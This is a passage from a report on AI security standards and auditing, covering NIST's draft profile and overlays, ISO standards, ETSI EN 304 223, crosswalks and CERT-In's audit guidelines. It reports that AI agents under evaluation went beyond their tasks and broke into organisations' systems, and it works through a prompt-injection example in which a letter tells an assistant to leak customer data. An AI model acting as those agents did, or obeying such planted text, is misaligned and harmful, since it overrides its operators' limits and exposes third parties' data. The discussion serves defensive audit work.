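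NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), written for a working session on 28 April, set out four options. NIST could refine the three priority levels, add a fourth for work that has to come first, replace the levels with a measure of how far AI considerations differ from traditional ones, or drop the priorities altogether, the option it preferred.

NIST gave several reasons against ranking outcomes by priority. Priorities differ between a hospital and a shop, and a firm that already follows a profile for its sector could end up with two conflicting rankings. Priorities for AI may also go out of date quickly. A low ranking could make it harder for a security team to get money for something its organisation considers critical. NIST also pointed to its profiles for satellite networks and for positioning and timing systems, neither of which ranks outcomes.

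The argument about conflicting rankings is the strongest one for removing the priorities, but the change would leave heads of security with more work. When NIST began the project, it heard that they were already busy and could benefit from prioritisation. Without it, they would have to rank the 106 outcomes themselves. Auditors would lose less, because an organisation could change its priorities anyway, although an auditor could at least have asked a firm why it had lowered a priority from 1 to 3.

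The session slides also show how hard the alternative measure would be to apply. In a mock-up, NIST rated the AI-specific difference for PR.AA-01 as "Minimal" under Secure, where AI systems may need their own accounts, and "Substantial" under Thwart, where standard practices apply. By the scale's definition, the ratings should be reversed, though they may have been placeholders.

The phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply", which NIST uses where AI does not materially change what a security team does, also drew criticism. NIST gives the example of encryption, since encrypting a model's weights is no different from encrypting other stored data. Commenters objected that organisations interpret "standard practices" differently, and that in regulated industries the phrase may include legal requirements. Some argued that language models face threats, such as prompt attacks and the theft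 of weights, that go beyond standard controls. One suggestion was to agree on minimum standards for areas such as monitoring data, AI agents' permissions and recovery testing, which would have turned part of the profile into a baseline.

NIST preferred to reword the phrase as "No AI-specific cybersecurity program considerations were identified." It also considered a definition reminding organisations to apply their existing safeguards to AI components, their connections with other systems and their outputs, but favoured a shorter one without the reminder. The reminder would have been useful in an audit. The recruiting firm may encrypt all its databases but keep its model files in an unencrypted folder because whoever wrote the encryption policy overlooked them. When a row has no AI considerations, an auditor should still check that the ordinary safeguard covers the AI system.

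### What the workshops asked for

At the second workshop, in January 2026, participants wanted practical resources to help organisations, especially smaller ones, apply the profile, but they also asked NIST to avoid guidelines so specific that they would soon be out of date. They wanted more examples of AI agents, worked use cases, and a filterable spreadsheet or machine-readable version of the profile. They described testing AI systems as a common difficulty and discussed whether performance metrics, benchmarks and certification could help. For the supply chain, they suggested cryptographic signing and AI bills of materials.

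On 3 August 2026, NIST published two reports titled *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop*, one for each of its workshops. The first (Megas, Snyder and Patrick, 2026) covers the April 2025 meeting, which discussed the concept paper that preceded the draft. That meeting's themes included the larger attack surface that AI creates, supply chains and access control. The second (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) covers the January meeting and lists governance, the stability of the profile over time and the need for a consistent vocabulary among its main themes.

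Participants in three working sessions in the summer of 2025 said that it was often unclear who in an organisation was responsible for AI risk, and that they had trouble recognising when a product they had bought contained AI. Either problem can prevent an audit from starting, because an auditor needs a list of the systems in scope and a person responsible for each.

The overlays are NIST's main answer to the requests for practical detail. NIST announced them in August 2025 in *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*, in response to feedback from the profile's first workshop.

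### The overlay changes individual controls

An SP 800-53 control is an instruction, often with blanks for the organisation to fill in, such as how frequently to do something. A companion document, SP 800-53B, groups the controls into baselines for systems where a security failure would have a low, moderate or high impact. An overlay adapts these controls to one type of system. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that an overlay's writers can select controls, modify their wording, fill in their blanks and add guidance.

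NIST proposed five use cases:

- an assistant built on a generative model, such as a chatbot
- predictive AI, for example in hiring or credit decisions
- a single AI agent
- several AI agents working together
- the work of AI developers.

The fifth use case draws on SP 800-218A, a NIST profile of secure software development practices for generative AI and "dual-use foundation models", which are large general-purpose models that could also be used for harm. SP 800-218A identifies the parts of a model that are critical for security and good practices for protecting them. NIST wants to match these practices to SP 800-53 controls so that developers can manage them with their existing procedures. If resources allow, it plans to do the same with AI 800-1, its draft guidance on preventing the misuse of dual-use foundation models. Until NIST matches the SP 800-218A practices to controls, an auditor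 who wants to assess a developer against them using SP 800-53 has to do the matching.

NIST started with an overlay for predictive AI and issued an annotated outline of it in January 2026 (NIST, 2026). The overlay covers two business tasks. In one, a company predicts when its machines will need maintenance. In the other, a company scans résumés, predicts which candidates will succeed, and updates the model after interviews and hires. To choose controls, NIST takes the attacks in its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, looks for the SP 800-53 controls that would reduce them, and tailors those controls to the tasks. It also looks for risks that no existing control addresses.

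The outline assumes that the organisation has already implemented the whole moderate baseline. NIST asked for comments on this assumption and said it would revisit it. The assumption is reasonable for a federal agency with a moderate-impact system. The recruiting firm, however, may never have used SP 800-53. If it adopted only the overlay, it would have advice on monitoring for poisoning attacks but might lack the basic safeguards underneath. The overlay can also include an enhancement (an optional addition to a control) without the control itself, because NIST assumes that the underlying computer system already has that control. An assessor should test these assumptions before turning to the overlay. If a cloud provider hosts the model, some of the underlying controls will be the provider's responsibility.

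The outline discusses 11 controls and enhancements and lists 48 more as candidates. Five of the 11 are already in the moderate baseline, and for these the overlay explains how to apply the existing control to AI. The other six are additions to the baseline. One of them, SA-15(01), covers quality metrics for development, and the overlay adds that an organisation should not deploy a model that fails to meet the organisation's own metrics. The organisation sets the threshold, but the assessor can then compare it with the test results.

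The least-privilege control (AC-06), for example, already limits each user to the access their work requires. NIST adds that this applies to machines as well as people, and suggests giving training pipelines, the services that run the model and the agents that monitor it their own identities, with access only to specific data and models. At the recruiting firm, the program that retrains the model should be able to read the interview results it learns from, but not employees' salaries.

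Another entry, on unauthorised commands (SI-03(08)), is less convincing as a pattern for later overlays. NIST recommends checking incoming data for system commands "much in the way that SQL injection attacks are identified". This makes sense for a résumé scanner, which should never receive a command. It will help much less with a chatbot, whose users give it instructions in ordinary language, so NIST will need different advice for the generative overlay.

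### One control from the catalogue to a finding

Vulnerability Monitoring and Scanning (RA-05) is the only one of the 11 for which NIST proposes to fill in a blank. In the catalogue, the control requires an organisation to scan its systems and applications for vulnerabilities at a frequency it chooses, and when someone reports a new vulnerability that might affect them. The organisation must analyse the results, fix genuine vulnerabilities within a time it also chooses, and share what it learns with the staff who run similar systems.

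The overlay partly fills the first blank. Under it, the organisation scans when it deploys the system, after significant changes to the model or the pipeline, and at intervals it sets based on a risk assessment. NIST also advises organisations to adapt their tools to the unusual components of predictive AI, such as machine-learning frameworks, specialised libraries that change often, and model files.

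A separate publication, SP 800-53A, gives assessors a procedure for every control in the catalogue. Each procedure breaks the control into statements, which the assessor marks "satisfied" or "other than satisfied". For RA-05, one statement is that the organisation has defined how often it scans, and another is that it scans that often. The assessor can examine documents and records, interview staff, or test a process or mechanism. SP 800-53A suggests what to look at under each method, and the assessor decides how deeply to look and how large a sample to take.

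NIST has not yet published procedures specific to the overlays. The April slides say only that the overlays can use the existing guidelines. Applied to the recruiting firm, the three methods might look like this:

| What the assessor has to establish | Examine | Interview | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm scans at deployment and after significant changes | Dates of scans beside the model's change log | The person who decides which changes are significant | Make a significant change in a test environment and see whether a scan follows |
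| The scans cover the AI components | The scanner's target list beside the inventory of models and libraries | The engineers who update the libraries | Install a library with a known flaw in the test environment and see whether the scanner reports it |
| The firm fixes vulnerabilities on time | Repair records beside the firm's own deadlines | The person responsible for the model | Scan again for a flaw that the firm has marked as fixed |

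Firms and assessors will argue most about the word "significant". Suppose the firm retrains its model every month on the latest interviews and hires, but has scanned after only four of the last 12 updates. If its written definition excludes routine retraining and the four scans match that definition, the assessor can find the statement satisfied and still criticise the definition. If the firm has no written definition, the assessor cannot tell whether the other eight updates needed a scan. The finding should then be "other than satisfied", because the firm has not defined when it scans.

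A good result on RA-05 is also only weak evidence that a system is free of targeted poisoning and model poisoning, the attacks NIST associates with the control in the outline. A scanner compares software with lists of known flaws. It can find an outdated library through which an intruder might reach the training data, but it is unlikely to detect that a model has learned to favour résumés containing a particular phrase. To look for that, the assessor needs evidence under other controls, such as the threat modelling in SA-11(02) or the monitoring in SI-04(02).

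NIST's proposed overlay leaves the wording of all 11 controls unchanged, and for ten of them it adds only to the discussion, the explanatory text that accompanies a control. The assessment statements in SP 800-53A follow the control's wording and its blanks, so an assessor who applied the existing procedures to the letter could find all ten controls satisfied at a firm that had ignored the advice on AI. NIST could fix this by moving the most important advice into the control text, which its format for the overlays allows. A firm and its assessor could instead agree in the assessment plan to treat the advice as criteria, but this would not make audits of different firms comparable.

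### Where the drafts stand

The executive order of 29 September 2026 replaced "AI" with "SI" in federal usage, so the Cyber AI Profile is now the Cyber SI Profile, and the overlay project COSAiS is now COSIS.

NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* page, which already uses the new name, lists the profile's status as "Reviewing Comments". After the April session on priorities, NIST held one in May on agents and other technical subjects and another on formats. The remaining steps on the roadmap are an initial public draft, a third workshop, possibly a second public draft, and the final version.

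The overlays are further behind. NIST originally hoped to release the first one for comment early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. Its January outline set a target of the third quarter, which ended on 30 June 2026, for two drafts: an overview of the method (IR 8605) and the predictive overlay (IR 8605A). Volumes on generative AI, developers and agents were to follow, with the whole series final in 2027 if resources allowed. As of 20 October 2026, NIST's project page still had only the August 2025 concept paper and the outline.

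An organisation can use the drafts now, but an auditor who cites them should give the version and date. The next draft of the profile may drop its priorities, even if a firm has already built its 2026 security plan around them.

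## How far ISO certificates and ordinary security work already cover an AI baseline

NIST's overlays assume that an organisation already runs a general security programme and needs only some additions for AI. Many firms can show an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate as evidence of such a programme. How much more they should have to prove under an AI baseline depends on what the certificate covers and how much of the baseline restates ordinary security requirements.

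### What an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate covers

An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate covers only the sites, departments and services that the organisation chose to include in its management system, and it states this scope. Suppose an insurer's certificate covers "data centre operations", and the insurer also has an AI assistant that reads customers' claims letters, looks up their policies and drafts replies. The certifier may never have looked at the assistant.

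Within the scope, the firm assesses its risks and chooses controls to reduce them. It then checks for omissions against Annex A of the standard, a list of 93 controls under four themes (organisational, people, physical and technological). In a statement of applicability, the firm lists the controls it considers necessary, gives its reasons, records whether it has implemented them and explains why it left out any of the 93. Two firms can therefore hold certificates with the same wording and run different controls. A customer has to ask for the statement to find out which controls a firm has in place.

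*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an ISO certificate as evidence of a management system, not of security. Its example is SolarWinds, a network software maker that had ISO 27001 and SOC 2 attestations the whole time attackers had access to its software build process.

The risk assessment is the weak point for AI, because ISO/IEC 27001 leaves the firm to identify the risks. If the insurer's staff considered stolen laptops but not hostile claims letters, the statement of applicability may contain nothing about the letters. A certification auditor can criticise a thin assessment, but the standard has no list of AI threats to compare it with.

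### What ISO/IEC 42001 and 27090 add

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the first international standard that sets requirements for an AI management system. It has the same structure as ISO/IEC 27001, so a firm can run both systems together. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026), Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 has 38 controls under nine objectives, and other annexes explain how to implement them and list AI-specific sources of risk, such as models whose accuracy drifts over time.

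The main addition is the AI system impact assessment, which concerns harm to individuals, groups and society. An information security assessment would typically cover what a leaked policy file would cost the insurer, while the impact assessment also covers the effect on a customer whose claim the assistant misreads. Some of the controls, including those on data provenance and event logs, bear directly on security.

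ISO/IEC 42001, like ISO/IEC 27001, governs an organisation's processes rather than a particular system. Its provenance control, for instance, requires a process for recording where data came from, so an auditor assessing one model would still need to sample that model's records.

ISO/IEC 27090 is the part of the 27000 series devoted to attacks on AI. ISO/IEC (2026) published it on 14 October 2026, after about four years of work. It aims to inform organisations of any size about the consequences of security threats specific to AI systems and how to detect and mitigate them. According to ISO27001security's commentary, *ISO/IEC 27090*, the standard covers at least a dozen threats, including poisoning, evasion, membership inference, model theft and prompt injection, with about a page on each. Separate clauses cover how general information security applies to AI and how mitigations interact with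 threats and with one another. The annexes match attacks to assets and life cycle stages, describe AI versions of conventional attacks, and cover federated learning, in which several parties train a model without pooling their data.

The commentary criticises the standard for concentrating on deliberate attacks by capable outsiders and mostly ignoring bugs, design flaws and insiders. For an auditor, the more important limit is that ISO/IEC 27090 is guidance, so a firm cannot fail it. Its list of threats still helps with the weak point in ISO/IEC 27001, because the insurer's auditor can now ask why the risk assessment omits prompt injection when a standard from the same series describes it.

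### Sorting the 72 provisions

Two questions are enough to sort the provisions of EN 304 223 by how much they add to ordinary security. The first is whether a provision deals with something specific to AI, such as training data, model weights, prompts, attacks on models or the actions a model takes by itself. Mentioning an "AI system" or "model" does not make a provision specific to AI if "software" would do as well. A provision that covers nothing specific to AI restates ordinary security.

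Each remaining provision counts as an adaptation of ordinary security to AI if ISO/IEC 27001 or SP 800-53 already imposes the same kind of duty on other systems, and as new if neither does. The counts below are judgements based on the wording of each provision and do not come from ETSI.

| Principle | Restated | Adapted | New |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Raise awareness of threats and risks | 2 | 3 | 0 |
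| 2. Design for security | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 4. Enable human responsibility | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 5. Identify, track and protect assets | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| 6. Secure the infrastructure | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 7. Secure the supply chain | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 8. Document data, models and prompts | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 9. Test and evaluate | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 10. Communicate with users | 4 | 1 | 0 |
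| 11. Update, patch and mitigate | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 12. Monitor behaviour | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 13. Dispose of data and models | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **All provisions** | **36** | **28** | **8** |
| **Those with a "shall"** | **24** | **23** | **2** |

Half of the provisions restate ordinary security requirements. The clearest example is the duty to publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, which any software company might have. A firm with a good security programme that covers its AI systems will have evidence for most of these provisions. A few of them, such as the duty to show End-users the written justification for a poorly documented component, go beyond usual practice for reasons that have little to do with AI.

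The 28 adapted provisions include least privilege for an AI system that uses other systems. In an ordinary access review, the insurer would check whether the assistant's account can read the policy database and whether it needs that access for its work. For an AI system, the reviewer also has to consider that anyone who can send the insurer a letter may be able to influence how the assistant uses the account. The assistant may therefore need narrower permissions than a clerk who does the same job.

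Three of the eight new provisions concern human oversight of the system and its outputs. Two are about documenting where public training data came from, including the address of each scraped page and the date. Two more recommend checking whether a model's outputs let users reconstruct its training data or gain unintended influence over the model. The last recommends monitoring a model's internal states where this would help against security threats.

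Only two of the eight are requirements, and both are conditional. A Developer has to document public training data if it used any, and a firm has to back up human oversight with technical measures if it counts oversight as a control. The insurer rents its model and has trained nothing on public data, so no new requirement applies to it unless it counts human oversight as a control.

Some of these placements are debatable. SP 800-53's provenance control, SR-04, could count as a general equivalent for documenting training data, although it suits a component from a known supplier better than millions of scraped pages. A stricter reader might count four adapted provisions as new: re-running evaluations on released models, communicating threats that nobody can resolve, matching a system's use to the sensitivity of its training data, and watching for changes in a model's behaviour. That would bring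 the number of new provisions to 12, a sixth of the standard.

### One risk in four documents

Indirect prompt injection is a good test of the adapted group because ordinary security has long dealt with hostile input. For the insurer, the attack would be a claims letter with hidden instructions for the assistant to include another customer's policy details in its reply. The table gives examples of questions an auditor could derive from each document.

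| Document | Where the risk comes up | What the auditor would ask | What a good answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Risk assessment and statement of applicability | Did you consider that a letter could give the assistant instructions, and which controls did you choose? | Whether the controls work against this attack |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Risk and impact assessments, event logs | Whom could a hijacked assistant harm, and could you reconstruct what it did? | Whether anyone can hijack it |
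| SP 800-53 | Input validation (SI-10), least privilege (AC-06), access enforcement (AC-03) | Which inputs does the system check, and what can the assistant's account open? | Whether an input check can recognise a hostile sentence |
| EN 304 223 | Threat analysis, permissions, testing, notice of unresolved threats | Where are the test report, the permission settings and the notice to users? | How many attacks may succeed |

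The three SP 800-53 controls come from *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), which matches 15 threats to the catalogue and recommends that each organisation choose its controls by risk assessment. The two access controls are more useful here than the third, input validation (SI-10). If the assistant's account can open only the file of the customer who sent the letter, the hidden instruction cannot make it open anyone else's. Input validation was designed for fields with an expected format, such as a date or a policy number, but a claims letter can contain almost any sentence. SI-10 has an optional enhancement for injection attacks, but the methods it suggests include keeping data separate from commands, which nobody can yet do reliably inside a language model.

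An auditor can ask for the most evidence under EN 304 223, because it requires both the testing and the notice to users. Under ISO/IEC 27001, equivalent evidence would exist only if the insurer had recognised the risk and chosen to test for it.

### How crosswalks are built and where they mislead

Firms that face several standards at once often use a crosswalk, a table that matches the requirements of one standard to those of another. The first step is to list the individual obligations in each source. *UGAF-ITS* (2026), a crosswalk for intelligent transport systems, took 55 from ISO/IEC 42001, 37 from the EU's AI Act and 62 from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023. It left out the AI Act's procedural items, such as those on market surveillance.

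*UGAF-ITS* then merged the 154 obligations into 12 controls and assigned 20 pieces of evidence to them, so that one record could be used for all three frameworks. Each control links to the clauses behind it. These links are essential because a control covers almost 13 obligations on average, and without them an auditor who sees that a firm "meets" the control cannot tell which obligations it has met. The paper tested its catalogue with software on four deployment scenarios and does not claim that the results show readiness for compliance in practice.

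The simplest crosswalks record only that two items are related. NIST's *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024) describes a more careful method, which includes a form of mapping based on set theory. In that form, the person making the match must choose one of five relations: one requirement is a subset of the other, is a superset of it, is equal to it, intersects with it, or is not related to it (NIST glossary, *Relationship*).

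These relations limit what a firm can conclude from a match. If requirement A is a subset of requirement B, a firm that meets B also meets A, but meeting A does not establish B. If the two only intersect, meeting one does not establish the other. A firm also cannot chain intersecting matches together, because A may intersect with B, and B with C, while A and C have nothing in common. A firm that maps ISO/IEC 27001 to an AI baseline through a third framework may therefore have shown very little about whether it meets the baseline.

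An ISO control can match a baseline provision even when the evidence for it comes from a different system. The access control in Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001 corresponds closely to ETSI's provision on permissions. But if the insurer's certificate covers the data centre and another department runs the assistant, the evidence behind the certificate doesn't cover the assistant's accounts. Dhiman argues more broadly that because ISO/IEC 42001 applies to an organisation and the AI Act to a system and the parties responsible for it, a table that lines up their clauses can lead readers to think one substitutes for the other. He calls such tables incomplete and sometimes misleading, though he also builds a shared set of controls, which he has not tested in the field.

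A table can show which control matches a risk more easily than how much of the risk that control covers. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* matches data poisoning to SI-7, a control on the integrity of software and information. The match is reasonable but partial, because integrity tools typically detect changes to a file after someone has recorded its correct state. They would detect an intruder's changes to the training set in storage, but not malicious text that was already on a web page when the developer copied it.

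Two matched requirements can also call for different evidence. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), about a common method of connecting models to tools, matches the injection of hostile content to controls in both ISO standards. These include data masking, leakage prevention and acceptable use in ISO/IEC 27001, and AI policy and data quality in ISO/IEC 42001. The insurer could show an auditor masked bank details and a signed AI policy. The masking would limit what a hijacked assistant could reveal, but neither would show whether a letter can hijack it.

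Summary scores are another difficulty. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry association, compared version 1.1 of its AI Controls Matrix with other frameworks and counted how many of the matrix's 247 controls each framework matched.

| Compared with | No gap | Partial gap | Full gap | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSI AIC4, a German catalogue for AI cloud services | 210 | 34 | 3 | Highest |
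| ISO/IEC 42001 | 145 | 97 | 5 | High |
| AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents | 70 | 73 | 104 | High |
| EU AI Act | 50 | 112 | 85 | Moderate |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework and its generative AI profile | 18 | 119 | 110 | Lower |

AIUC-1 has the same rating as ISO/IEC 42001, although it has less than half as many full matches and 104 full gaps instead of five. The Alliance says 97 of those gaps are deliberate, because AIUC-1 leaves those subjects to ISO 27001 and SOC 2. That is a fair account of the standard's purpose, but a firm that holds only AIUC-1 would still lack those controls. The counts show only how much of the matrix each framework covers, so NIST's framework may have content that the matrix lacks despite its low score.

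The Cloud Security Alliance's earlier comparison with ISO/IEC 42001 was more helpful for firms certified to both that standard and ISO/IEC 27001. Its *AICM to ISO 42001 Mapping*, released for public review in 2025, marked each control as fully, partially or not aligned. Where ISO/IEC 42001 matched only partially, the mapping listed controls in ISO/IEC 27001 and its companion 27002 that might close the gap. An auditor can look up each of these controls and check whether the firm applies it.

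### What comparative studies have found

Several studies have tried to measure how well existing frameworks cover AI security. *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) examined three of them line by line: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a data protection toolkit from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office, and ALTAI, the EU's checklist for trustworthy AI. It found 136 recommendations that could weaken security if someone followed them as written. Five researchers worked independently, and four industry experts checked the results.

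The researchers rated the likelihood and severity of each concern to calculate a risk score. They concluded that NIST's framework leaves 69.23% of the identified risks unaddressed and that 80% of the high-risk concerns in the British toolkit remain unresolved. Agreement between the researchers was high, at 0.84 to 0.90 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They therefore read the texts similarly, but this doesn't show that the weaknesses would matter in practice. The percentages are also shares of the problems the researchers found in each text, rather than of a general list of attacks on AI. The study acknowledges that none of the three frameworks is mainly a security standard, so it is more useful as a warning to firms that treat them as security standards.

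Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, scored 16 frameworks on a three-point scale against each of 193 threats to systems in which several AI agents work together. They used generative AI to produce about 1,700 candidate threats, which one certified specialist reviewed first, and sorted the final 193 into nine categories. The Agentic Security Initiative of OWASP, a non-profit software security project, scored highest, at 65.3%. Average scores were lowest for non-determinism, the tendency of a system to behave differently on the same input (1.231), and for data leakage (1.340). The researchers had expected at least 2 for both.

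Nguyen and colleagues also report that no framework covers a majority of any category, which is hard to reconcile with the overall figure of 65.3%. This may be because the percentage is a share of the maximum score. If the scale runs from 1 to 3, a framework that addressed nothing would still get a third of the points. The choice of threats also works against the general frameworks. The researchers instructed the AI model to explain why each threat differed from those in NIST's existing publications, so the list favors threats that NIST has not already covered.

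*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) compares approaches on eight dimensions and finds that documents such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework offer guidance but no fixed way of turning evidence into a repeatable result. The paper uses the comparison to introduce its own framework, so the dimensions may favour it, but the finding is consistent with EN 304 223, which sets no pass marks. All of these comparisons are between documents, and none involved auditing the same working system against a general standard and an AI baseline to see which audit found more.

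### A separate baseline or an extension

ETSI has published a baseline specific to AI, EN 304 223, which describes AI security as a subset of cybersecurity. Its catalogue, AI in ETSI (2025), also lists TR 104 030, which applies the Critical Security Controls, an existing general set, to AI.

The case for a separate baseline is partly commercial. Hall argues in *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI*, a post for the British government department behind the original Code, that organisations can cite a common baseline in contracts and purchasing, and that it clarifies which party in the supply chain is responsible for what. The insurer could require EN 304 223 from its supplier instead of asking for an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, checking its scope, reading the statement of applicability and then asking separately about AI.

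*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, argues that risks such as training data poisoning do not fit existing audit procedures, and that regulators lack practical ways to verify compliance even with the AI standards they already have. The first claim supports writing separate requirements for AI, but the second weakens the case for adding more, since new requirements would not give regulators a way to check compliance.

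The attack on Ultralytics, an AI software library, is a better argument for improving ordinary security than for writing separate AI rules. Supporters of separate rules often point to attacks on firms that had passed their audits, and The Hacker News (2025) gives Ultralytics as an example. In December 2024, attackers got into the library's build environment and added malicious code after the review but before publication, and firms that scanned their software components still installed it. Attackers did much the same to SolarWinds, which had nothing to do with AI. The relevant duty in EN 304 223, to follow secure software supply chain processes, is one of the 36 that restate ordinary security.

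The other 35 restated provisions also support the case for extension. A firm that already has evidence for them gains little by collecting it again, and Dhiman describes organisations that keep separate inventories and risk registers for each AI framework. Security staff raised the same concern when they asked NIST not to duplicate existing work. An extension also keeps the insurer's AI assistant within the incident plan and access reviews that cover everything else. A separate AI programme could create an inventory that the main security team never reads.

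The main risk of an extension is that AI remains optional, as it does under ISO/IEC 27001 and in most of NIST's draft overlay for predictive AI. The 28 adapted provisions matter most here because they turn advice on AI into provisions an auditor can cite, and 23 of them are requirements. A certified firm like the insurer could add them and the eight new provisions to its existing audit as a short supplement. A start-up with no security programme would need the other 36 as well, and a complete, separate baseline makes the most sense for that kind of firm.

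## Audit manuals that turn requirements into checks

An insurer that adds AI provisions to its existing audit still has to agree with its auditor on what evidence to collect and how much is enough. SP 800-53A partly settles this for the controls in NIST's catalogue. In 2026, the Indian government and the Cloud Security Alliance published manuals for AI. The Indian government's guidelines mainly determine how closely and how often an outside auditor has to examine an AI system, while the Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines list what the auditor should examine.

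### India's guidelines and their risk tiers

India's national cybersecurity agency, the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), released its 107-page *Artificial Intelligence Security Auditing Guidelines* on 4 November 2026. According to The Legal 500's *CERT-In's AI Security Auditing Guidelines* (2026), they apply whether an organisation builds its own AI, buys it or uses someone else's model through an API. They also cover systems that process Indian data or serve Indian users. The guidelines exclude purely rule-based automation with no statistical learning, which makes their scope clearer than that of EN 304 223. For example, they cover a bank's decision tree for scoring loans if a program learned it from past loans, but not if the bank's staff wrote the rules by hand.

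Each system receives a score from one to four on each of eight risk factors, including the seriousness of possible harm, the system's autonomy, the sensitivity of its data, the scale of its impact, its exposure, how easily the harm can be undone, and how well anyone can assess the system. A composite of the scores places the system in a low, moderate, high or critical tier, according to the bands in section 5 of the guidelines.

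The scores measure inherent risk, meaning the risk before any safeguards, so a firm cannot assume that good controls put a system in a lower tier. The tier decides whether an independent auditor will examine those controls. If controls lowered the tier, a firm could avoid the audit by claiming to have the safeguards that the audit was meant to check. Missing information does not justify a low score either, so a firm that rents a model from a secretive supplier does not get a lower score for knowing little about the model.

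Some characteristics raise the tier regardless of the composite score. CERT-In's triggers include privileged access to production environments (the live systems a business runs on) and the lack of a reliable way to stop a system, roll it back or put it into a safe state. Without triggers, a single serious danger could be missed in the composite. If eight scores of one to four are simply added, the total falls between 8 and 32. A program that maintains a company's servers might score four for autonomy and one for everything else, for a total of 11, which is close to the minimum even if the program can delete every company database.

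The factors still leave room for dispute. Suppose the insurer's claims assistant serves customers in India. Its data is sensitive because it reads letters about illnesses and accidents, but its autonomy is harder to score. The assistant drafts replies and a clerk sends them, so the insurer will argue for a one or a two. An auditor could object that the clerk's approval is a control and shouldn't lower the score. A sensible test is whether the assistant could send a letter if the clerk did nothing. If its account has no permission to send, low autonomy is part of the design. If the insurer has only told its clerks to read the drafts first, the auditor has good reason to score the assistant as though nobody reads them.

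### What each tier requires

According to The Indian Express' *CERT-In sets six-hour reporting deadline for AI security incidents*, a system's tier determines how deep and frequent its audits are, how independent the auditors must be, and how much documentation, human oversight and monitoring the system needs. The table combines accounts from The Legal 500, Hindustan Times and *CERT-In's AI Audit Rules Need Teeth*, an opinion piece in The Quint by cybersecurity specialist Subimal Bhattacharjee.

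| Tier | Who checks the system | What else CERT-In expects |
|---|---|---|
| Low | The organisation itself, through a self-assessment or basic internal review | Small firms and start-ups may use simplified documents |
| Moderate | An auditing firm on CERT-In's approved list, at least once a year | More formal documentation |
| High | An auditing firm on the list, once a year or every six months where the risk warrants it | A fuller risk and impact assessment, and security testing |
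| Critical | As for high | Continuous monitoring and a red-team exercise every year |

CERT-In makes no exceptions for small firms in the two highest tiers. If auditors find two or more critical problems, or give an unsatisfactory opinion, the organisation needs a new audit within three months.

That rule on repeat audits is unusually definite, but its effect depends on how the auditor counts critical problems. Suppose the assistant's account can open every customer's file, and the insurer's log does not record which files the assistant opened. One auditor may report two critical problems, while another may report only one, for access control, and mention the log under it. The insurer usually pays the auditor and would prefer the single finding. Even with one critical problem, the auditor can still trigger a repeat audit by giving an unsatisfactory opinion.

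An audit can cover nine domains:

- governance and accountability
- data quality, privacy and life cycle
- management of model risk
- ethics, bias and fairness
- explainability and transparency
- security and resilience against attacks
- continuous monitoring and drift
- human oversight
- suppliers and the AI supply chain.

Accounts differ on how many of CERT-In's nine domains apply to a low-risk system. Aryan (2026), in *Cert-In calls for AI security audits, six-hour incident reporting by firms*, reports that firms should cover all nine regardless of risk. The Quint reports that low-risk systems need only governance and security, and that the other seven begin at the moderate tier. The Quint's account is more plausible because CERT-In allows a basic internal review for low-risk systems, but a firm should check the tier requirements in the guidelines before dropping seven domains.

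The list's nine domains extend well beyond security. One of them is fairness, which EN 304 223 barely touches. A specialist in breaking into networks may know nothing about how to test it. Bhattacharjee argues that assessing fairness and explainability requires statisticians and experts in the field where a system is used. The government counted 237 approved auditing firms in March 2026, but CERT-In has not said how many have the AI expertise that the audits call for.

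### Logs, incidents and records

CERT-In specifies some things that ETSI leaves open, such as how long to keep logs. It requires 180 days, with synchronised clocks across all the AI components. Investigators need synchronised clocks to put events in order. If the mail server's clock runs four minutes ahead of the model's, nobody can be sure whether the assistant opened a stranger's policy before or after it read the hostile letter.

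Firms must also be able to trace training data, configurations, prompts and later changes in a way that outsiders can verify. An auditor could choose one reply that the assistant drafted in July and ask which model version, system prompt and documents produced it. CERT-In makes the AI bill of materials an audit item for live AI systems, scaled to each system's complexity and risk. The agency's *Advisories* page lists separate technical guidelines on such records, now in version 2.0.

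The guidelines also go beyond security for generative AI. They require an organisation to have a policy against making deepfakes of real people without their consent, and to label the media it generates with a record of origin. A firm could meet EN 304 223 in full without having such a policy or labelling its media.

Organisations must report AI security incidents to CERT-In within six hours, whereas ETSI's baseline does not require them to notify any authority. An auditor can easily check the deadline, but it helps only if the organisation notices the incident. In October 2026 CERT-In disclosed that AI agents under evaluation had gone beyond their tasks and entered Indian organisations' systems. According to The Quint, none of the victims noticed, and the model providers reported the intrusions. An auditor who only compares incident reports with their deadlines could find no fault with such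 a victim. Auditors would do better to test detection first, for example by having a test account open files it has no reason to open and seeing whether anyone raises an alarm.

Only some AI failures are incidents of this kind. The insurer probably has to report it if a hostile letter makes the claims assistant disclose another customer's policy, but probably not if the assistant misreads a date and drafts a wrong refusal. Bhattacharjee recommends that CERT-In publish examples showing which failures count as incidents.

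### The weakness of self-rating and the unclear legal status

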